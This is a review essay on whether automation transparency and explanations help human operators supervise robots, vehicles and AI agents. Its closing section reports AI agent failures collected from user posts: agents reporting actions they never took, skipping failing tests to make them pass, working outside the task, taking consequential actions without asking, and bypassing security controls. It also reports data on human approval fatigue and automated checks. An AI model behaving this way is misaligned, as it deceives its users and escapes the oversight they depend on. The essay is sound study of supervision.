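Van de Merwe and colleagues tested a ship's collision-avoidance system by asking 34 navigators to judge traffic situations with varying amounts of the system's analysis visible. The navigators understood the situations better when they could see more of the analysis. They were professionals judging a familiar problem, so the result is more persuasive for ships than another experiment with students would be.

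Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, also tested experts, but their results are harder to interpret. Twenty-four Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, handled four tasks at once in a simple simulator. They watched for warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. When the software estimated that a pilot was overloaded, it either took over a task or suggested doing so and let the pilot decide. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would take over a task or return it to the pilot.

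The summary says that the panel worsened the pilots' understanding, their ability to predict what would happen, their multitasking and their monitoring of the warning lights. It recommends hiding the panel by default. But the average scores in the same document mostly point the other way:

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the current situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
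| Prediction (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Score on the warning lights | 65 | 67 | Yes |
| Workload as rated by the pilots (0 to 100) | 61 | 61 | No |

These figures average the sessions in which the automation took over by itself with those in which the pilot decided. Only the result for understanding matches the summary. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, and a mix-up over those signs might explain part of the contradiction. It would not explain the result for prediction, because they did not reverse that score. Until they resolve the contradiction, the study is a poor reason either to hide such panels or to show them.

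The large gain in prediction should also be interpreted cautiously. One of the sample questions asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, and a pilot could answer this without knowing what the automation was about to do.

The evidence on awareness is therefore positive for the navigators and unclear elsewhere. People generally learn what a display shows them, but whether they understand the whole situation better depends on what the display leaves out and what it distracts them from.

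### Does it raise trust, and should it?

Boyce and colleagues predicted that more transparency would raise trust, although Chen and colleagues had cautioned a year earlier against expecting this. Trust rose from 57 to 61, on a questionnaire with a maximum of 77, in the group that saw the surrounding hazards but no projections, and fell slightly in the other two groups. The overall pattern was barely statistically significant, and no comparison between individual groups was significant.

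*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants who received more information trusted the robot more. It concludes that such displays help people calibrate their trust appropriately. That doesn't follow, because the robot may not have deserved the extra trust.

The first IMPACT experiment raises a similar problem. Trust increased with transparency, but the software was wrong three times in eight at every level, so trust can't have matched reliability equally well throughout. Perhaps people trusted the software too little when they saw only its routes, and the extra information corrected this, or perhaps they came to trust it too much. Their decisions improved, which suggests the first explanation, but better information can improve people's decisions regardless of how much they trust the software.

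Seeing a machine fail seems to affect trust more than reading its reasons. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes a later Autonomous Squad Member study led by Julia Wright. Participants watched simulated teams of soldiers and a robot complete a training course. The soldiers always reacted correctly, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted events. Participants who saw the robot make an error trusted it less and rated it as less reliable, even if it made no further errors. Their ratings recovered slowly. They also remained less confident in their own judgement of the robot than people who had never seen it fail.

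Showing the robot's underlying logic did not prevent any of this. It increased trust only in the robot's ability to collect and filter information. Every version of the robot explained its actions, the reasons for them and their expected outcome, and the experiment varied only whether participants also saw the logic beneath those reasons. The study is sometimes taken to show that explanations don't matter, but it didn't test a robot that gave no explanation.

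It would have been worrying if explanations had cancelled out the effect of errors. An operator who sees a robot misread a situation has learned something about its reliability, and a fluent explanation is no reason to forget that. An explanation could help by showing the conditions in which the robot is likely to repeat the error. If the operator learns that the robot mistook a shadow for a ditch, for example, they might supervise it more closely when the sun is low and leave it alone on a cloudy day.

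The information on the panel had no significant effect on the pilots' trust, but they showed more trust when they could decide for themselves whether to hand over a task. Transparency generally has unpredictable effects on trust, and an increase in trust is not in itself a benefit.

### What does it cost to read the display?

Chen and colleagues expected transparency to increase workload, but experiments have mostly not found an increase. Workload did not rise in the first IMPACT experiment, and Boyce and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), which covers the same two convoy experiments, reports that RoboLeader's reasons did not increase overall workload in either one. Participants with the fuller map found the work less mentally demanding when they saw reasons. The pilots'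 own ratings did not change.

One explanation is that a display can save as much thinking as it requires. If it doesn't show why the software passed over the nearest uncrewed vehicle, the operator has to work out the reason, perhaps by looking up each vehicle's equipment in a separate menu. An icon that shows the reason gives the operator more to read, but they no longer have to search for it.

The results for decision time are similar. Response times did not rise with transparency in the first IMPACT experiment. In Wright's second experiment, where the reasons were longer, people took about 12.5 seconds per decision when they saw the reasons and 10.9 seconds when they did not, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The simulation paused while they decided, so the extra time had no consequences for them. A real convoy would have kept moving, and at 50 kilometres an hour it would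 have travelled about 22 metres further in that time.

These findings come from displays that researchers carefully designed for one robot or a small team. Clutter is likely to be a bigger problem in practice. The most detailed Autonomous Squad Member display had four icons for the robot's present state, four for its expected state, and three kinds of map area, each of which could be good or bad and certain or uncertain. An operator could probably learn to read this for one robot, but ten robots would need 80 status icons in addition to the map.

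Designers often try to save space by packing several facts into one symbol. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about how far to trust a system. They point out that users would have to memorise many combinations, and that icons with different meanings could look almost identical.

Even simple visual codes can conflict between designs. In the vehicle-selection design, opacity shows how well a vehicle suits a task, but the Autonomous Squad Member used it to show uncertainty. Chen and colleagues discuss one design in which a larger icon means a quicker arrival and another in which it means a better overall fit, and they also mention smaller icons as a sign of uncertainty. Someone who moved between these systems could easily misread a faint or small icon and would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

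Uncertainty is especially hard to show well. Chen and colleagues found conflicting evidence on the best format, though they lean towards graphics and ranges over exact probabilities, which people often misread. They cite an air traffic control study in which coloured symbols for uncertainty improved people's judgements, but adding the aircraft's projected path brought no significant further improvement. Extra information may therefore make a display slower to read without improving judgements.

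Where the information appears probably matters more than how much of it there is. Van de Merwe's review found that results varied with how well designers had built the transparency information into the display that operators already used for their main task. Operators can read the reason for a proposed route at a glance if it appears next to the route. If it appears in a separate panel, they have to find it, read it and then return to their original task.

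### Can operators look away more?

The two IMPACT experiments, Wright's two convoy experiments, the two Autonomous Squad Member studies, the navigator study and the aviator study all tested transparency. Only the aviator study reported how much people looked at tasks the automation was handling. The other seven measured some mix of decisions, understanding, workload and opinions while people were already looking.

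Because of how the seven experiments were designed, none would have shown it even if a display had halved the number of times people needed to look at the machine. RoboLeader and IMPACT prompted participants whenever there was a decision to make, so they never had to choose when to check. The students who monitored the squad robot had no other job and would have gained nothing by looking away. The navigators judged situations that the researchers showed them.

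Vogl and colleagues tracked the pilots' eyes and calculated what share of the time they spent looking at each task came while the automation was performing it. The panel had no significant effect on this share for any of the four tasks. With the panel, the average fell for the radio calls but rose for the other three tasks, including from about 15 to 23 percent for the fuel task. These results give no sign that the panel let pilots look away.

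This is only weak evidence against transparency. The panel showed why the automation had taken over a task but not how well it was performing, so pilots still had to look at the tanks to know whether the fuel was balanced. The automation was also deliberately imperfect, with target scores of 80 to 85 percent, so some checking was sensible. A display that reliably showed whether the fuel was within limits might have given a different result.

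Letting pilots choose when to hand over a task had a clearer effect. They spent about 13 percent of their looking time on the automated fuel task when they made the decision, and about 26 percent when the software took over without their approval. Pilots may watch less when they have agreed to the handover and know what to expect. But they may also have handed over the fuel task less often, or only when it was easy, and either would lower the figure even if their trust hadn't changed.

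Wright's convoy experiments offer some indirect evidence, because participants had to search the camera feeds for threats while they supervised RoboLeader. If RoboLeader's reasons had freed their attention, they should have spotted threats more accurately. Wright reports that this appeared to happen with the sparse map, but not with the fuller one. The researchers also used an eye tracker to estimate mental workload from people's pupils and from the number and length of their fixations. It could also have recorded how often people looked at RoboLeader's messages and how often at the road.

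A display that makes each look more informative can still leave an operator with less free time. Someone who looks at a machine for 30 seconds in every five minutes gives it a tenth of their attention. If a richer display stretches each look to 45 seconds, the operator has to cut back to one look every seven and a half minutes to stay at a tenth. Whether operators do cut back is an open question, and they may look more often because they find the display interesting.

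A fair test would give people a second job that mattered to them, let them decide when to open the machine's display, and make failures rare. Researchers would count both how often people looked at the display and how many failures they missed. Fewer looks would mean that the display had safely saved attention only if people missed no more failures. If they missed more, the display had made them complacent, and researchers who counted only looks would mistake this for success.

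Of the three levels, projected outcomes seem the most likely to pass such a test, because an operator can use them to decide when to check next. Chen and colleagues describe a display for a vehicle that has lost contact. It shows where the link failed, where the vehicle was heading, the route it will follow on its own and where it will go once contact returns. With such a display, the operator of an underwater vehicle could see that it was due to surface at 14:20 and work on something else until then. If it had not surfaced by 14:30, the operator would have reason to suspect a problem.

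But the projection is only as accurate as the information behind it. The electronic map on the *Royal Majesty* showed the ship where its officers expected it to be until it ran aground. An operator who plans to look away until 14:20 needs some sign that doesn't depend on the vehicle's plan and would show a serious fault before then.

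## Do explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones?

Some autonomous machines can explain their decisions. These explanations help an operator catch mistakes only if explanations of bad decisions look different from explanations of good ones. Experiments on explanations for vehicles have mostly measured how far people trust and understand the machine, rather than whether they can spot its mistakes. Experiments with AI systems that give advice have tested this more directly, and in some of them explanations made people more willing to accept bad advice.

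### Explanations for underwater vehicles

Heriot-Watt University and the software company SeeByte developed MIRIAM, the chat interface for underwater vehicles whose answers come from a decision tree based on an expert's commentary. In the tree, described in *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), the upper branches hold general reasons for a manoeuvre, such as getting a GPS fix, and the leaves add details, for example that the fix will improve the data from the next survey. The software rates its confidence in each possible reason as high (above 80 percent), medium or low (below 40 percent), and fills in a prewritten sentence. Military and energy customers prefer fixed wording because their procedures already use set phrases.

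The expert comes from the same group as the operators, so Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expected the explanations to match the way operators already think. But the tree contains only the causes the expert mentioned. If the expert never mentioned a leak, the chat can't suggest one, and an operator who asks about an unexpected ascent may get a list of harmless reasons.

To find out which style of explanation works best, the group recruited 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers. Each person watched videos of three missions with one style of chat, then rated the chat on a seven-point scale. A separate questionnaire measured trust.

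| Style of explanation | Helped me understand how the vehicles work | Helped me understand what they were doing | Worth reading | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 72% |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 68% |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons scored best on everything except trust, but only the differences in understanding were statistically significant. Even those differences are less certain than they look, because the test statistics are too large for 21 people whose scores overlapped so much. The analysis presumably treated each person's ratings of the three videos as if they came from different people.

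In one of the videos, the most likely reason for a manoeuvre changed as more data arrived, so the chat seemed inconsistent to people who had seen only one reason. This may be why giving a single reason did badly. A short list of possibilities avoids the problem and adds only a few words.

Nobody in the study had to decide whether a vehicle was behaving correctly, so the ratings show only which explanations specialists find clear. A clear explanation of a bad decision could be worse than none. Users had also told the developers informally that phrases such as "it is likely" might reduce their confidence in the system. But an uncertain reason should reduce confidence, so operators' preferences may be a poor guide to which explanations they should see.

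### A robot that explains itself from its own calculations

An explanation can also come directly from the calculations behind a decision. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested a simulated robot that scouted buildings for a human partner. The robot's planning software used sensor readings to estimate the probability of hidden dangers, and chose the recommendation with the best expected result. It stored each of these quantities explicitly, so a template could turn any of them into a sentence.

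Participants searched eight buildings in each of three missions. The robot entered each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation and had to restart the mission. Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen. The robot gave some people only its recommendation, and told others how confident it was or what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected.

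The analysis covered 140 people. The table gives the results for those with the faulty robot. The last two columns are estimates based on how often people obeyed the robot, how often they were right, and the robot's error rate of about one recommendation in six.

| What the faulty robot reported | Correct decisions | Missions completed | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
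|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 72% | 52% | 4.3 | 78% | 57% |
| Recommendation and confidence | 92% | 97% | 6.2 | 96% | 28% |
| Recommendation and sensor readings | 87% | 94% | 6.1 | 91% | 34% |

Someone who always obeyed this robot would have been right about 83 percent of the time. People who heard only its recommendations were right less often than that, and people who got either kind of explanation were right more often. The people who got explanations followed more of the robot's good advice and less of its bad advice.

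The explanations worked because the robot had other sensors that could contradict the camera. If the microphone picked up hostile voices while the camera saw nobody, the robot's confidence fell, and people who heard the separate readings could notice the conflict themselves. Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right.

Trust in the faulty robot also rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted it more because the extra information made it more useful. That seems right, since a robot that signals doubt deserves more trust than one that makes the same mistakes without warning. The rise in trust was therefore probably not a failure of calibration, though it looks like one.

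People who saw only confidence figures rated their understanding of how the robot made decisions at 5.5 out of 7, almost as high as the 5.7 from people who heard the sensor readings. But nobody can learn from a confidence figure that the camera is broken. People's ratings of their own understanding, which were also the main result of the underwater study, are therefore weak evidence that an operator could diagnose a fault.

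### Revealing errors or persuading people

If explanations reveal errors, people who get them should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If explanations persuade people regardless of whether the machine is right, people should accept more of both. In signal detection theory, the first effect raises *d′* and the second makes *c* more negative.

Research on self-driving vehicles has often measured trust, but higher trust is compatible with either prediction. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (2025), reviewed 25 studies of such vehicles for lessons about autonomous ships. Explanations generally raised trust, though not always significantly, and they improved understanding wherever researchers tested it. But a passenger who feels calmer when told that the car is slowing for a pedestrian may feel just as calm when the car has mistaken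 a lamp post for a pedestrian. The review also covers only studies published between 2015 and January 2023, half of which had 40 or fewer participants.

An older experiment supports the persuasion account, although the persuasion may have done some good. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students use an automated aid to search photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

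When an aid is reliable, such an explanation remedies disuse. However, Wang and colleagues point out that the students received it before they started, so it served more or less as an excuse for the aid's later mistakes. It applied equally to every photograph, so it could not help anyone identify the ones the aid had got wrong. Presumably it would also make people more forgiving of a bad aid.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) provide a much better test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They ran experiments with 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews,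 these were highlighted words or passages that supported the answer. For the law-school questions, the researchers supplied a short argument for the AI's choice, even when it was wrong.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts.

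The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving people's accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants had learned to rely on the AI less. Asked how they had used the AI, about 9 percent of participants described using the explanations to read faster, and only 5 percent described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

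Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the arguments for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. They may have doubted the AI's answer without being able to find a better one.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, reports an even larger effect of bad advice. The analysis covered 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of meals. On the meals it got wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, but people who saw its advice with an explanation found it only 8 percent of the time.

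To make other participants think first, the experiment had them choose before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. Across these three groups, participants found the right ingredient in 27 percent of the meals that the AI got wrong. Over all the meals, they did about as well as the people who saw the advice at once (57 percent against 56), which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, although people often cite it as evidence against explanations.

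### Telling people about a model's limits

The AIs in those two experiments were wrong in 16 to 35 percent of cases. Current systems make fewer mistakes on such tasks and write more fluent explanations, so those experiments are a poor guide to how many errors people would miss today. More recent research has not settled the question. Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review, which covers explanations among other methods, found improvement, harm and no clear effect in roughly equal numbers of studies.

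A developer can also tell people in advance where a model is weak. In May 2026, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reported a trial of this approach with 418 adults in the UK. Each person looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, each shown with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five sets of pictures, which differed in how well the AI performed, and one of five introductions. Four of the introductions showed no examples, confident predictions, uncertain predictions, or both kinds. The fifth showed both kinds and also explained that blurring, rotating or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

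This warning had small and inconsistent effects on how closely people's ratings matched the AI's performance. The mismatch depended much more on which set of pictures a person saw. For trust in individual predictions, the picture set explained about 31 percent of the variation in the mismatch, and the introduction added about 3 percent.

Part of that contrast would appear even if nobody noticed that the AI's accuracy differed between sets. If people rated their trust at about 70 out of 100 for every set, the gap between trust and accuracy would still vary with the accuracy. Differences between sets accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings.

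People's ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 pictures, but nobody told them which predictions were correct. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, by contrast, people who got immediate feedback learned within minutes how to interpret an AI's confidence. Participants in the skin-lesion trial were also not asked to accept or reject a diagnosis. Someone who rated the AI at 70 after the warning might still have ignored its diagnosis of a blurred photograph, which is what the warning should make people do.

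### Making an answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task, so many people do neither and accept the system's answer. An explanation should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

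One study used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit.

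Further experiments varied the effort of checking and the reward for correct answers. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but were tedious to follow, and people who got them accepted as many wrong answers as people with no explanation. When the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that over-reliance is more a judgement, perhaps an unconscious one, about whether a check is worth the effort than a fixed human weakness.

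Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. For example, checking whether a completed path through a large maze crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. The pair did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three, so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already available.

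If they are right, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the machine reached its decision. MIRIAM might give a GPS fix as the reason for an ascent that something else triggered, but the operator can still check by waiting for a new position from the surface. If none arrives, the operator has grounds to suspect a fault.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Planning software proposes routes for an underwater vehicle that must stay out of a prohibited area. One route in ten crosses the area, which wastes 80 minutes of survey time. The operator can plan a safe route by hand in 20 minutes. An operator who checks the proposed routes catches 95 percent of the bad ones and replans those by hand.

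| What the operator does | Time spent checking | Average time lost per route |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the route without looking | 0 | 8.0 min |
| Reads the sentence "This route avoids the prohibited area" | 0.2 min | 8.2 min |
| Compares a list of coordinates with the chart | 15 min | 17.3 min |
| Looks at the route drawn on the chart | 1 min | 3.3 min |
| Plans every route by hand | none | 20 min |

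The sentence is useless because the software would print it for a bad route too. It could also do harm by reassuring an operator who would otherwise have looked at the chart. The coordinates contain the same information as the drawn line, but checking them takes more time than it saves. If a bad route wasted 400 minutes, the operator would lose an average of 40 minutes by accepting routes without looking and only 19 by checking the coordinates, so the operator should check them. The people who earned 50 cents per maze responded to higher stakes in the same way.

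Even the drawn line shows only whether this route crosses the prohibited area, not whether a shorter safe route exists. Fok and Weld predict that someone who has to pick the nearest of three exits would need to see the shortest path to each, because the path to one exit doesn't show how far away the others are. A path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable. Checking a route against a chart also can't reveal an obstacle that the chart leaves out.

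Many decisions have no equivalent of the drawn line. An AI may give a sensible reason for a wrong answer. For example, it may label a film review positive and highlight a compliment, although the review ends by condemning the film. It may also give a bad reason for a right answer. A person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer, or at best has to solve the problem from the beginning. In other cases nobody can check the answer in advance because chance affects the outcome. For example, whether a vehicle's battery will last the mission may depend on currents it has not yet encountered.

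Catching an error also does little to help someone who has no better answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10 percent of the time and two people who can verify its answers perfectly. Working alone, one person is right 80 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. With the AI, their accuracy rises to 82 and 55 percent. An operator who correctly rejects a submerged vehicle's decision may only be able to abort the mission.

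### What the cost of checking leaves unexplained

If an explanation is too much trouble to check, people should do about as well as they would without it, as happened with the written maze directions. But Bansal and colleagues' participants accepted more wrong answers when they saw highlighted words or a written argument, and the effort of checking doesn't explain that increase. Readers may treat an argument as evidence in itself, which they wouldn't do with a list of left and right turns. If so, fluent explanations carry a risk that dull ones don't, which matters for AI agents that write persuasive accounts of their own work.

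The results from the faulty robot are also hard to reconcile with the argument. Its confidence figure did not let anyone verify that a building was safe, yet people who saw it made the most correct decisions. They knew to be careful when the figure was low, and the precaution, putting on the gear, took only 30 seconds. Fok and Weld treat confidence as a baseline for comparison with explanations, so this result doesn't strictly contradict them. But it does mean a machine can help people tell its good decisions from its bad ones without giving them anything to verify.

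Finally, the argument applies only to a decision that someone is already examining. An operator supervising a machine must first decide whether to examine a decision, and an explanation on request arrives only after the operator is worried enough to ask. Explanations might still reduce checking in the long run by teaching operators which surprises are harmless. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can give people a better general picture of a system, and Chiyah Garcia and colleagues wanted to study how operators' understanding develops over longer missions. The experiments described here each took at most a few hours of a participant's time, too short to show whether operators who have heard many good explanations ask for fewer or stop noticing bad ones.

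## How much supervision do AI agents need in practice?

How closely an AI agent needs watching depends on the task. The available data mostly shows how much supervision people give, which may be more or less than the agent needs. Much of it comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale, and from companies that sell agents.

### What goes wrong when people delegate

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in Reddit communities where people talk about AI agents. They were looking for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user did not expect. For example, an agent might fix a bug but also rewrite three unrelated files. They excluded cases where the agent was simply incapable of the task, such as when it tried to fix a bug and couldn't.

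They defined 23 categories in seven groups, then used a language model to search the whole collection. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%); using far more resources than the task needs (9.1%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%); departing from the expected course (11.5%) |
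| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions the agent did not take (10.3%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%); taking consequential actions without asking (4.2%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names, for example |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skipping failing tests when asked to make them pass, for example |

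The most common complaint is that an agent keeps running without making progress. Occasional checks work well for this problem, because it is easy to recognise and wastes more the longer it goes unnoticed. Departures from the expected course are harder to supervise. In some of these cases, the agent did something other than what the user had approved, and an operator who has read a plan carefully may feel entitled to stop watching once it is approved.

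Over the 18 months, adherence failures, which include ignored instructions, fell from 31 to 21 percent of complaints. The share of stopping and resource failures, which include runaway and idle work, rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so people gave them bigger jobs, which offer more chances to waste time and money.

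That is plausible, but part of the rise occurs because the shares must add up to 100 percent. Suppose 31 of 100 reports concern adherence and 25 concern stopping and resources. If adherence reports fall to 18 and nothing else changes, the share concerning stopping and resources rises from 25 to 29 percent. The measured rise is about ten points over the whole period, so this effect probably accounts for only some of it.

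These percentages don't measure how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys or alarms them and can't post about failures they never noticed. Two communities, one for Claude users and one for people who run models on their own computers, wrote 57 percent of the posts, and the collection leans towards programming. In a test sample, the language model was nearly always right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

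### Which failures people notice

In July and August 2026, the researchers followed this up by asking 73 frequent agent users, most of them software engineers or researchers, to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Each person then read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether they had encountered each type of failure, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

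Participants' memory was a poor guide to the failures they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure unprompted. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 who read about it had experienced it. The ranking of failures on Reddit was also almost uncorrelated (0.03) with how many participants had experienced each one. A company that asks its staff what goes wrong with their agents will probably get a short and unrepresentative list.

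Participants generally judged failures harder to notice when they also judged them more serious, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the 23 categories. Bypassing a security control scored highest for severity, at 4.2 out of 5, and exposing information scored 4.1, while asking for permission unnecessarily scored 1.9. If these judgements are right, an operator who glances at an agent's work now and then will mostly catch the less serious failures.

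Many of the judgements were guesses, though. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated security bypasses had experienced one, and only 1 of 14 had experienced an exposure of information. People who had experienced a failure generally rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who found it plausible but had never experienced it. People may therefore overestimate how serious rare failures are and how hard they are to notice. But someone whose agent switched off a security check may never have found out, and so would have reported that it had never happened. The scores for any single failure are also rough, because each category had only 14 to 17 raters.

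Researchers have paid little attention to some of the failures people encounter most often. Eleven of 17 raters had experienced runaway or idle work, but Mittal and colleagues found no agreed name for it in the literature and only three papers on reducing it. None of those papers involved an agent working on a user's behalf.

### What supervisors do

After a failure, the longer-term remedy participants described most often was giving the agent new instructions, which made up 36 percent of such remedies. They tended to check the agent's work by hand after it misrepresented something, and to restrict its permissions after it overstepped its authority.

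One participant's agent went beyond its task. The participant reviewed everything the agent had changed, discarded it all and redid the fix alone. They now read every change before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary. Yet they rated the failure as only slightly serious and were fairly willing to delegate again, so the severity scores can leave out a good deal of lost work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to measure how often people step in. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

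Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The extra interruptions may be a sign of active monitoring, as the company believes, but an agent that runs without approvals also has more opportunity to go wrong within a turn. And users interrupt only when they notice something, so someone who interrupts 9 percent of turns might be catching nearly every error or very few.

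In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which fits the Reddit complaints. Some were unrelated to errors, such as the 7 percent in which the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An operator doesn't have to guess when to check on an agent that asks at the right moments, but the logs aren't enough to tell whether this one did.

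The best sign that agents came to need less supervision comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The improvement may be partly due to the staff having had four more months to learn how to give it instructions.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because if 97 percent of them are harmless, a careful reader would approve 97 percent too. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't settle the question either, because a plan gives the user much more to disagree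 with.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

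The testers did poorly, but better than chance. If they rejected harmless requests 3 percent of the time, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests of any kind, their *d′* would be about 0.8, where 0 is chance.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, so a developer guarding a real database may do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start.

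Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so they would have added very little to it. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that the check still lets 11 percent of the commands through.

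At some point, 62 percent of users had either switched off approvals for the commands an agent runs on their computer or clicked "don't ask again." A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Suppose a developer gets 100 requests a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Each request takes five seconds to click through, which adds up to about eight minutes a day. At the testers' catch rate, the developer would stop one dangerous command every 74 working days, after ten hours of clicking.

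Reading each request properly might take 30 seconds and catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones. The developer would then spend 50 minutes a day reading requests and stop a dangerous one every 11 days, catching nothing on the other ten. That is more than nine hours of reading per catch. Neither habit is worthwhile unless a dangerous command would take longer than that to fix.

Most supervision of AI agents probably goes into actions that users could undo. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

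Approval rates are becoming a less useful measure of supervision because agents now ask for approval less often. Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its own automatic review mode interrupts the user in only about 7 percent of chats.

### The hours that supervision takes

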